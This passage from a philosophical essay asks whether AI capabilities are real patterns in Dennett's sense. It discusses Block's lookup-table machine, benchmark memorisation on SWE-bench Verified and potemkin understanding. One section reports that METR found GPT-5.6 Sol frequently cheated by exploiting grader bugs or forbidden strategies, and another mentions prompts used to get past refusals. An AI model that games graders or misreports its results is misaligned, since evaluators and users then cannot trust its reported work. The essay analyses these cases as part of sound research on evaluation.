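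Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm for this work but expect less tidy answers. They warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there. They also point out that if linguistic competence requires a circuit that computes some function clearly and exactly, we won't find that competence in a human brain either. This is a serious problem for component realism, because most of us would rather give up the requirement than conclude that fluent speakers have no grasp of grammar.

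Futrell and Mahowald cite a principle from Cao and Yamins that does support the component realist. The principle is that a problem with many competing constraints has few solutions, so different systems that solve it should resemble each other inside. For example, both the primate brain and artificial networks trained to recognise objects begin by detecting edges, whereas a less constrained problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, can be solved in dozens of ways. If programming is similarly constrained, good coding models might also share an internal structure.

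Resnik (2026), in *Are language models models?*, doubts that we can assume models with the same skill share an internal structure. Sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Even if good coding models did share a structure, it might look nothing like the skill, just as an edge detector helps a network recognise cats without being particularly cat-like.

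### When the pattern will break

The component realist is right that mechanisms matter for prediction. Two mechanisms can produce the same results on every task we have tried and different results on the next one. An extreme case is a model that has stored the answers, but this can also happen with models that have learned a rule.

A network learning to turn statements into questions could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?", but the first turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?" According to Futrell and Mahowald, McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that an older kind of network learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later trained language models on the same data with a different objective, and these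 learned a rule based on sentence structure. Someone who knew which rule a network had learned could have predicted its mistakes before seeing any.

Knowing a model's mechanisms can also help us predict what kind of mistakes it will make. If Claude 3.5 Haiku adds as Lindsey and colleagues describe, it may get the last digit right even when it estimates the answer's size poorly. For 36 plus 59, it would then give 85 or 105 instead of 95. We should therefore expect some errors of exactly ten, which we couldn't have inferred from knowing only that the model usually adds correctly.

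Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and predicted the motions of the planets with epicycles, circles that move along other circles. Futrell and Mahowald report that some critics compare neural networks to epicycles, which can fit any path if we add enough of them, so we learn nothing from them about how planets really move. The objection has less force against Dennett's criterion, because every added circle makes the description longer. Ptolemy found a real pattern in the planets' positions, and astronomers relied on it for centuries. But his system also implied that Venus could never look almost full, and in 1610 Galileo saw it almost full through a telescope.

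Dennett concedes a similar point about people. He imagines that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both interpretations have predicted her behaviour well, but only Brown predicts that she will kill herself. Dennett grants that a close enough look at the details just beforehand, or perhaps much earlier, would have favoured Brown. But anyone who looked that closely would have to do far more work, and would no longer be predicting from her beliefs.

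The extra work may be more worthwhile for AI models than for people, because researchers can copy a model, run it again and change its internal states. What they learn can show where a capability ends, but not that it was missing on the tasks where attributing it to the model gave good predictions. If we discover why a model's sums are sometimes wrong by ten, we have found a more detailed pattern, as Brown did in what Jones treated as noise, but the model can still usually add.

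## Memorised answers, lookup tables and exploited graders

A model that has stored the answers to a test can get a perfect score without any skill in the subject. This seems to show that good results are never enough for a capability, and that we have to look inside the model. A defender of real patterns can usually reply that the results were good only in some situations, while the claimed capability would have to cover more. Whether the capability is real then depends on the range of situations we claim it covers. This reply is hardest to make about a machine whose stored answers cover the entire range.

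### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block describes a machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It converses by typing. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After each further sentence from the person, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, until the hour is up.

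Block uses the machine to argue against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He grants that the machine has this capacity, but says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, which even a dull person has.

By Dennett's criterion, "replies sensibly" is a real pattern in the machine's behaviour. Block quotes an estimate that there are $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. It takes about 100 bits to pick out one of the grammatical sentences, and about 50 to pick out one that makes sense. Knowing that the machine's replies will make sense therefore saves about 50 bits per reply, or 2,500 over the 50 replies it might give in an hour. We would save just as much in describing Aunt Bertha herself. The machine's memory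 is like a bit map of its behaviour, since it lists the replies one by one, but the criterion applies only to descriptions of behaviour, not to how a system produces it.

So the defender must either accept that the machine can converse or add a condition that excludes it.

It is easier to accept that Block's lookup-table machine has a capability than that it is intelligent. Anyone who wanted an hour of sensible conversation could rely on the machine to provide it. Block denies only that the machine thinks, and a defender of the real-patterns view doesn't have to claim that it does. But evaluators also use words like "reasoning" and "understanding" for capabilities, and these may partly describe how a system gets its results. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, cites Block's machine in arguing that outputs alone can't show that a model reasons or understands. A defender can accept this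 about reasoning but not about coding, because someone who asks whether a model can code mostly wants to know what programs it will write.

Dennett added a condition when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. According to Block, Dennett counts sensible replies as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block's machine violates this condition. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the machine has to store about $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

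Block makes three replies:

- The condition is about internal processing. Anyone who adopts it has conceded his main claim, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what produces it.
- If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our minds may only postpone it for long enough. If postponing it is enough, a version of his machine with a smaller table and some conversational tricks might qualify.
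- A condition added to exclude one machine may not exclude the next. Block imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Its search doesn't explode, but he thinks it is arguably unintelligent too.

The first reply is correct, but conceding Dennett's condition doesn't make anyone a component realist, because the condition limits how much a system may store and doesn't require a part that corresponds to each capability. The condition also resembles his criterion for patterns, since it requires, roughly, a machine smaller than the bit map. Even so, if we accept it, we can no longer tell from behaviour alone whether a capability is real, and being able to do so was much of the view's appeal.

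Requiring the right history instead would not help. Block says in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, and Dennett denies that the history of the dots in frame F puts a bar code there.

For AI capabilities, it seems better to say only that the machine can converse for an hour. After that it has no replies left, whereas Aunt Bertha could go on. Block answers that the programmers could have prepared for a longer test, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. He is right that for any length we choose, a big enough table would pass. But each table runs out at some point, so it would be false to say that it can converse in general.

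Real evaluators will never meet such a machine. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, reports a calculation of how much information space and time can hold and transmit. Shieber concludes that a memorising machine could pass a conversation test of no more than a few seconds. Block says his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. So Shieber's result doesn't defend real patterns as a definition of capability in every possible world, but it does make a long and varied conversation good evidence that a system is more than a lookup table. Shieber has also argued that a test can reveal the extra conditions for intelligence, even though passing it doesn't logically guarantee them.

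### Tables with gaps

A lookup table small enough to build leaves out some inputs, and we can test a system on those. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements, and EQUATION uses the formula $d=\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance. In one assessment, LOOK-UP is right 83 percent of the time and EQUATION 76 percent.

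If LOOK-UP's table has entries for one second and two seconds, it has no answer for 1.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 11 metres. We can discover this difference without looking inside either system. LOOK-UP is still the better predictor for the times in its table, and it's true to say that it predicts how far things fall at those times. Chen and colleagues point out that it can also be hard to decide how general EQUATION's ability is. Good predictions in a vacuum might show that it understands falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

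Psychologists had to decide on a range in this way for Clever Hans, a German horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. An official study concluded in 1904 that Hans's abilities were genuine, partly because he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching people's expressions to tell when to stop. "Can do arithmetic" and "can read faces" predicted the same taps in ordinary performances, but only the second predicted the failures. By changing the situation, Pfungst learned something about the mechanism from behaviour alone.

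### Models that have seen the answers

The same method can distinguish "can code" from "knows these answers". Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 published coding tasks but only 30 of 100 new variants that require the same skills (the figures are invented). The published results alone don't favour either description, because both predict a high score on those tasks. If we expect the model to pass 90 percent of the variants too, describing its results on them takes about 237 bits by the formula for ideal code lengths, far more than the 100 bits of the bit map. If we instead say that the model knows the published answers and passes 30 percent of other tasks, describing the variant results takes 88 bits, plus about seven to state the second pass rate.

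On the real-patterns view, a model that has memorised a benchmark has a real but narrow capability, which seems right. The view also allows for partial skill, which our model shows by solving 30 percent of tasks it has never seen.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a real benchmark with this problem. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers select 500 repair tasks. By February 2026 it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for two reasons, one of which raises scores while the other lowers them.

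The first was that some of the automatic tests are faulty. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 tasks, or 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8 percent, they check for features that the description leaves out. Such faults make scores too low because working programs fail the tests. The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. But if all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

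The second reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Such exposure can inflate scores and hide the effect of a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled from Django's release notes when the option had been introduced.

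That example is less clear than it looks, because a programmer who knows Django well might also remember its release notes. Memorisation is much harder to deny for other tasks, such as one where GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix from a fragment of the description.

OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training and no longer show meaningful improvement in real software development. Its evidence establishes exposure, but not how much exposure raised the scores. OpenAI reports that models which had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, but a model that has seen a solution may still be able to find it unaided. The best way to find out would be to test the models on fresh variants of the tasks, which OpenAI didn't do. Until somebody does, the audit is a reason to withdraw the claim that high scores show coding skill, but not a reason to claim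 that the models lack it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. It later reported that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and it has since audited the benchmark for faults as well. We can't tell from the rise alone how much of it came from skill.

A good test on variants needs a check that the variants aren't just harder. Mitchell and Martha Lewis used people as the check in their study of analogies such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" GPT-3 had done about as well as people, or better, on four sets of analogy problems. Mitchell and Lewis made new versions of the letter problems with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well on these as on the originals, but the GPT models did substantially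 worse. These models are now old, so the result is more useful as an example of method than as evidence about current models. It also doesn't show that the models had memorised particular answers. Mitchell notes that a model without the general ability may still work out an answer from similar questions it has seen.

### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

A pattern that holds for people may not hold for models. A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so a teacher can ask for the definition and skip the other questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference is unsafe for AI.

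They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that sorts every relevant example into valid or invalid, and write $f^*$ for the correct one. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation $f$ that people might have,

$$f(x)=f^*(x)\text{ for all }x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

and no smaller set would do. Somebody who gets the keystone questions right therefore has the concept right. Keystones can be short because people misunderstand things in few ways. If there were only eight human interpretations of "haiku", three well-chosen yes-or-no questions could tell us which one a person had. But if models can misinterpret the concept in ways that people never do, the same questions may not be enough. A model that passes a keystone and still has the concept wrong has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the legendary villages with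 nothing behind their façades.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they had to use it in three kinds of task:

- When they had to say whether something was an example of the concept, the reported failure rate was 0.55. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled this figure so that guessing would score 1, so the models were wrong about 27 percent of the time.
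- When they had to produce an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 23 percent, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62 percent.
- When they had to edit something so that it did or didn't fit the concept, they also failed 40 percent of the time.

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

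Mancoridis and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that asking only for a definition is too little, since a teacher might also want to see a student apply the concept a few times. When they required some correct classifications as well, performance on further questions improved only modestly. The second is that people might fail the tasks too. They reply with examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. Giving people the same tasks would be more convincing, because people who understand a concept also slip. The paper's formal definition of potemkin understanding makes no allowance for slips, so a single wrong answer is enough to meet it.

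Another problem is that the models got only about 13 of the 224 definitions wrong, which is too few to show whether models that define a concept correctly use it any better than models that don't. The study shows that a model can define a concept correctly and still misuse it, but it leaves open whether a correct definition is evidence of correct use.

The failures are also weak evidence about what is inside the models. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to judge examples it had written. Disagreement, measured on the same doubled scale, ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. The researchers infer that models contain conflicting representations of the same concept, but they observed only conflicting answers to separate questions, which might have other causes.

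By Dennett's criterion, "understands the concept" can be a real pattern in people's answers but a poor description of these models' answers. "Explains it well and applies it less reliably" predicts their answers much better. The real-patterns view can accept this result, but it has to specify which kinds of system a pattern covers, as well as which kinds of task. Exam scores still have some use, since Mancoridis and colleagues accept that they predict scores on further questions from the same source, but most people use models for something other than exams. The percentages describe models available by early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones.

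### Which results count as noise

In all these cases, we at least know which results were passes. METR (2026) reported in June that it couldn't determine this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

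METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6's 50 percent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) explains this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

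| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A model's measured horizon can depend on how we count cheating. Suppose that in 100 attempts at long tasks, a model solves 40 properly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 57 percent if we exclude the attempts where it cheated. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 percent, so tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure and within it otherwise.

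Each way of handling cheating supports a different claim. If cheating counts as failure, we measure how often the model solves tasks within the rules, given its tendency to break them. This may underestimate its coding skill, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. If cheating counts as success, we measure how often the model passes by any means, which matters to someone worried about what it might do but not to someone who needs a working program. Excluding the cheating attempts changes the set of tasks. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

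METR chooses which claim about the model's ability to test, but that choice doesn't make the claim true. Definitions also account for only part of the uncertainty. An interval from 13 to 11,400 hours mostly reflects missing data, and more long tasks without loopholes would narrow it. METR says that none of the three estimates is a robust measurement, and that a horizon above 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

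Cheating is noise in Dennett's sense to someone who wants to know only whether the model can write a program. But cheating this frequent is also a pattern, and the description "exploits a grader when it can" may help predict the model's results on tests no one has run yet. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so this pattern, too, holds only within a range of conditions. A user who gives the model work that nobody will check needs to know about both its programming ability and its tendency to cheat.

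## Whether the middle position is distinct from its rivals

If one evaluator treats a model's cheating as noise and another treats it as a pattern, instrumentalists may feel vindicated. Defenders of real patterns let evaluators choose what to describe and how much detail to keep, and they accept that several descriptions of the same results can be good. They may differ from instrumentalists only in calling these descriptions real.

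The charge has four steps:

1. Two descriptions of a system can predict its behaviour equally well overall and still disagree about crucial cases.
2. When this happens, no deeper fact makes one of them the true description.
3. So whoever uses the descriptions has to choose between them on practical grounds.
4. Something we choose on practical grounds is a tool, not a discovery about the system.

Dennett accepts the first three steps, so he can only resist the last one.

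### What Ella believed

His example of the first three steps is the disagreement between Brown and Jones about whether Ella will kill herself. They attribute mostly the same beliefs and desires to her, but they idealise her in different ways and so sometimes bet differently.

Suppose that Ella does kill herself, as Brown predicted. Dennett denies that this would show, as it seems to, that Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Jones never claimed to be right every time, so he can count her death as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If each of them wins about as often as the other when they disagree, and neither can learn anything from his losses that would improve his interpretation, no deeper fact settles which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. Dennett says that the observer must then choose on "idiosyncratic pragmatic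 grounds".

An interpretation can still be plainly wrong. Someone might insist that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates and didn't mean to die, but he would soon need another story to explain why she made that mistake. Each story makes his description of her longer, until it is no better than a list of what she did.

Ella's friends would have an excellent reason to prefer the interpretation that better predicts suicide, even if it is worse at predicting what she orders in restaurants. But that reason comes from what they need to know, so it supports the charge instead of answering it.

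Davidson's reply to the charge is that we choose between Fahrenheit and Celsius on practical grounds, yet nobody concludes that temperature is only a tool. Dennett can't use this reply because he rejects the comparison. The two scales never disagree, since a simple rule converts any reading on one to a reading on the other, but no rule converts Brown's bets to Jones's.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales we choose. A realist can accept this about scales, since some choices, such as where to put zero on the Rasch scale, are like the choice of a temperature scale. The dependence on operations is harder for a realist to accept, because two sets of coding tasks may rank the same models differently.

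### Two divisions of coding skill

A case like Ella's could arise for coding. Suppose one evaluator divides coding skill into writing new programs and repairing old ones, and concludes that a model is good at writing and bad at repair. Another divides it into work on a single file and work on many files, and concludes that the same model is good at single-file work and bad at the rest. Most of the new programs in their tests fit in one file and most of the repairs span many, so the two evaluators nearly always predict the same result. But nobody has tested whether the model can write a new program that spans many files, and there the first evaluator predicts a pass and the second a failure.

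Testing the model on large new programs and small repairs could break the tie. If it passes the large new programs and fails the small repairs, the division into writing and repair is better. In that case the tie was due only to a lack of data and has no bearing on whether coding skill is real, because Dennett's argument requires a tie that survives further tests.

Suppose the evaluators test the model on 1,000 tasks (the figures are invented). They make the same prediction on 940 tasks and are correct on 880 of those. They disagree on the other 60, which are large new programs and small repairs, and the model passes half of each kind. Each evaluator is therefore correct on 30 of the 60, and on 910 tasks overall.

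Even with this tie, the customer isn't free to believe whichever evaluator she likes. The model passes half of the large new programs, so she should expect it to have an even chance with hers. Specifying the 90 exceptions takes about 436 bits with either division alone. It takes about 382 bits with both, because we can expect few exceptions where the divisions agree and treat the cases where they disagree as coin tosses. The second division therefore saves about 55 bits, and is worth adding if we can state it in fewer. By Suñé and Martínez's criterion, both divisions can be real, because each contributes something that the other leaves out.

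There is also a better description than either division, which is that repair and size are separate difficulties and each lowers the model's chances by the same amount. This fits the pass rates we get if the errors are evenly spread, which are about 94 percent for small new programs, 50 percent for the mixed tasks and 6 percent for large repairs. The evaluators were wrong to think they had to choose between the two divisions, and the second step of the charge fails in this case because there was a further fact to find.

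Dennett grants that many ties between rival interpretations will eventually break, and claims only that some need not. He may be right about people. But we can copy an AI model and test it on as many tasks as we like, so lasting ties between interpretations of its results should be rarer.

Another kind of disagreement could last forever. In a footnote, Dennett mentions two people who agree about everything a machine will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer. Similarly, one evaluator might describe a model as solving programming tasks and sometimes cheating, while another describes it as collecting points, sometimes by solving the tasks. If they agree about every output in every situation, no test can show which description is right. But neither can win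 a bet against the other, so a buyer who listens to either will know what to expect.

### What the observer doesn't choose

Even when we do have to choose, the last step of the charge is wrong, because a tool can also give us information about the world. A sailor may pick one nautical chart over another for its larger print, but the location of the rocks doesn't depend on her choice. Similarly, an evaluator may choose between two divisions of coding skill that both predict well, but whether a division predicts well doesn't depend on her choice either. If she divided the tasks by the day of the week they were written, she would almost certainly learn nothing about new ones.

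Dennett replied to Rorty that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns but not by betting on them. The reply works against anyone who thinks a description succeeds only because its users agree on it. It doesn't work against a more careful instrumentalist, who accepts that there is order in a model's results and that talking about "coding skill" is a good way to exploit it. He denies only that the skill is some further thing behind the order, and Dennett doesn't believe in that further thing either.

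In "Patterns" (1994), Norton Nelkin reads Dennett as an instrumentalist. Dennett cites the paper, then unpublished, when he asks what the pattern behind our talk of beliefs is a pattern of. He and Davidson would look for it in behaviour as it appears to someone already interpreting it. If we can see a pattern only after we start interpreting, we may naturally suspect that we put it there. The suspicion is weaker for an AI capability, because we can record the results first and look for patterns afterwards.

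In "Pattern and Being" (1993), John Haugeland asked what patterns are. Streetlight (2016), in *Reading for Feburary*, introduced the essay to an online reading group as both a reading and a critique of Dennett. Haugeland noticed that Dennett describes patterns in two ways, as order among elements such as dots and as things that somebody could recognise. Dennett himself says that this "loose but unbreakable link to observers" makes the word "pattern" attractive to someone who stands between instrumentalism and Fodor's realism.

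But if a pattern is whatever we recognise, we could never be mistaken about one. Haugeland replies that whether we have recognised something correctly depends on the thing itself, although the standards for correctness come from the whole pattern and not from its elements. In chess, for example, a piece of wood is a bishop because of its role in the game, whatever its shape, but a player who moves it like a rook has still made a mistake.

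Tables of test results, like chess, depend on human standards. An entry can be marked "pass" only because somebody has a standard for working programs. When OpenAI's engineers found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, they were applying such a standard to the table itself. So the instrumentalist is right that the data depend partly on us, since people decide what a program is supposed to do. But whether a given program does it is not up to them.

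### Succeeding when it tries

Two recent accounts of AI capabilities come close to the real-patterns view. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin with the old idea that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. It is unclear whether a language model tries to do anything, so they replace trying with a condition about explanation. On their view, a model can add if, under some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably gets the sum right whenever its output is best explained as directed at adding.

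One proposed way to test whether a model is trying to do a task is to change the question. Suppose a model answers "57" when we ask for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and stay the same when we ask for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to output 57 whatever we asked would also be right the first time, but its answer wouldn't change with the numbers. The evaluator throws away outputs that fail the test and counts successes among the rest. If the model succeeds reliably in at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

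Harding and Sharadin hold that one explanation of an output is better than another if it lets us predict more accurately what the model would do in other circumstances. "It is trying to add" therefore competes with "it is repeating a number from the instructions" much as two descriptions do in Dennett's account. They cite Dennett and remark that their condition might look like a step towards instrumentalism about trying, but they think nothing depends on whether it deserves the name "trying". A defender of real patterns can say that trying to add is a real pattern in the model's answers.

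The two views also agree about memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has memorised the label of every vase he sees. He lacks the general ability, yet an auctioneer who showed him only those vases could safely employ him. This matches the earlier conclusion that a model that has memorised a benchmark has a real but narrow capability.

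Because Harding and Sharadin require only one good prompt to establish a capability, someone might try to cheat by putting the answers in the prompt. They exclude this case because the model would be repeating what it had read, not trying to solve the problem. Dennett's criterion excludes it by counting bits. The prompt is part of the conditions in which the capability is supposed to hold, so its bits count toward the description. The answers to 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions take about 100 bits, as many as the results the prompt was supposed to help describe.

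A harder case is a model that seldom tries. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, which can make a model refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this training usually leaves the ability in place and makes the model less likely to use it. Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 requests for malicious code and writes working code in nine of the other ten cases. "It refuses" is an excellent description of the 1,000 results, but it leaves the nine successes as noise. For the ten attempts alone, "it succeeds" is a good description, but it saves only about five bits, not counting the bits needed to state it. A defender of real patterns would want more attempts, which evaluators might get with prompts that overcome the refusals. So would Harding and Sharadin, who think their method gives weaker evidence when a model tries on few questions. METR had a similar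 problem when it left out the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

Suppose the training works so well that no prompt could make the model try. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that it had lost the ability. But their definition might count it as able, since it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They are unsure whether that conditional is definitely true or false in such a case. One repair they consider is to require that the model have some real chance of doing what counts as an attempt. By Dennett's criterion, the model has lost the ability, since a pattern of successes can't exist in results that contain no attempts. This answer could mislead a safety evaluator, though, if a little retraining would bring the ability back. In that case, she should say that the model lacks the ability as it stands but that a slightly retrained version would have it.

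The views diverge over capabilities that no behaviour could distinguish. Harding and Sharadin suggest that "genuine" understanding of language may differ from mere sensitivity to which words occur together, even if the two would lead to the same behaviour in all conditions. They admit that their behavioural test couldn't distinguish the two, and say that we may have to look inside the model. A defender of real patterns can also include the model's internal states in her data. But if she defines a capability by the model's results alone, she has to say that the two are the same capability.

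### Dispositions and curves

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) hold that capabilities are dispositions, properties that consist in what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. To measure how fragile it is, we find out how much force it takes to break glasses of that kind. To measure a model's arithmetic, we should likewise decide in advance what makes sums harder, such as having more digits, and then find out how the model's success changes as the sums get harder.

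They write the result as $p(v\mid\pi,\theta)$, the probability of a behaviour $v$ given the features of the situation $\pi$ and the properties of the system $\theta$. The formula describes a capability if $\pi$ measures how demanding a task is, and what they call a propensity if $\pi$ measures incentives, such as whether anybody seems to be watching. The distinction may help with models that cheat. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) report in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that they can predict performance better when they account for propensities as well as capabilities.

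We can adapt the Rasch formula to this approach by using the number of digits as the difficulty. A model with an ability of 8 would then get half of eight-digit sums right, about 73 percent of seven-digit sums and 88 percent of six-digit sums. The algebra is the same, but difficulty is now defined before any model takes the test. Evaluators normally calculate difficulty from the results, and Voudouris and colleagues object that this is circular, because a hard task is then just one that many models fail.

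They compare an ordinary benchmark score to a bad thermometer, made by people who know nothing about heat but want to measure the temperature of a cup of tea. These people dip in some tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and their own hands. Five of their eight indicators respond, so they conclude that the tea has a temperature of 62.5 percent. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the number depends on which indicators they happened to have.

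The method Voudouris and colleagues propose is compatible with real patterns, although they seem to reject such patterns when they insist that a disposition is "not a statistical regularity" and requires a causal structure. They don't require evaluators to find the mechanism, and they regard measuring dispositions as logically independent of research into a model's internal workings. They ask evaluators to keep the model the same, vary the task and record how often the model succeeds. If a curve with one or two numbers summarises thousands of answers, it describes a real pattern by Dennett's criterion. Because the evaluators changed the task themselves, they also have evidence that its demands affect success, which they wouldn't get from correlations between scores. If the evaluators who divided coding skill had varied size and type of work separately, they could have found that both mattered.

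Their approach also solves a problem for the ladder of coding tasks described earlier. With only ten models the ladder saved no bits, so whether a model's coding level was a real pattern seemed to depend on how many other models somebody had tested. Voudouris and colleagues rightly say that a system's capability can't depend on which other systems the evaluator included. If a known feature such as the number of files puts the tasks in order, we no longer need to encode the order, and the ladder can save bits even with one model. If that model attempts 400 tasks and 10 percent of its results are exceptions, its level and the exceptions take about 196 bits, compared with 400 for the bit map. The roughly 204 bits saved are more than enough to specify which feature we used.

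Still, some real patterns are not dispositions. The correlation between coding and mathematics scores is a pattern across many models, and no single model has it. Some dispositions also don't make a useful pattern. A model might always pass the same 200 of 400 tasks, although those 200 have nothing in common. It would have a disposition to pass or fail each task, but no description of these dispositions would be much shorter than a list. Voudouris and colleagues might also hesitate to call this a capability, since they want measurements that extend to tasks nobody has tried.

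A defender of real patterns can therefore accept most of both accounts. She can use Harding and Sharadin's test to decide which outputs count as attempts, and the method of Voudouris and colleagues to learn how success depends on the task. She must add that the resulting description has to be short, and she must treat a claim about what a model would do as a claim about results that nobody has collected yet. A follower of Dennett can easily accept this second requirement, because Dennett treats every frame as part of a larger body of data.

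### Usefulness and prediction

Pragmatists judge ideas by what they help us to do, which can sound like Dennett's view. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) draw on both Dennett and Rorty in their pragmatist account of how we talk about AI. In *Large Language Models*, they argue that whether we attribute understanding to a model depends on how useful this is to us, not on whether the model actually understands.

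Dennett could accept many of van Dijk and colleagues' examples. If we think of a model as knowing or expecting something, we may find it easier to phrase a request, explain a mistake or work out what to type next. But they also mention, without recommending them, models that impersonate friends or dead relatives, which could console people. Suppose a lonely user believes her chatbot cares about her, but this belief predicts its replies no better than the description "it keeps the conversation pleasant". The belief may do her good and so have practical value, but by Dennett's criterion it gives her no reason to think she has found a further pattern.

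Van Dijk and colleagues also point out that different communities value different things. Scientists may reject a description that suits ordinary users because they want theories that are simple, have a wide scope and fit with other theories. Van Dijk and colleagues call these values pragmatic too, since the world needn't be simple just because our theories are. This is true of the world as a whole, but very few possible datasets can be recovered from a short description, so finding one tells us something about the data as well as our preference for simplicity.

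A 2026 proposal applies pragmatism to disputes about words such as "intelligence". It holds that AI researchers should ask what each definition helps them to do, rather than which one is correct. A definition might be justified because it predicts behaviour, suggests a benchmark or guides the design of a system. This standard is more permissive than Dennett's criterion, though it seems sensible as advice about research. As Voudouris and colleagues note, early thermometry made progress with mistaken theories of heat. Similarly, a definition of a capability could inspire a good experiment which showed that no such pattern existed.

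### Whether the difference is only verbal

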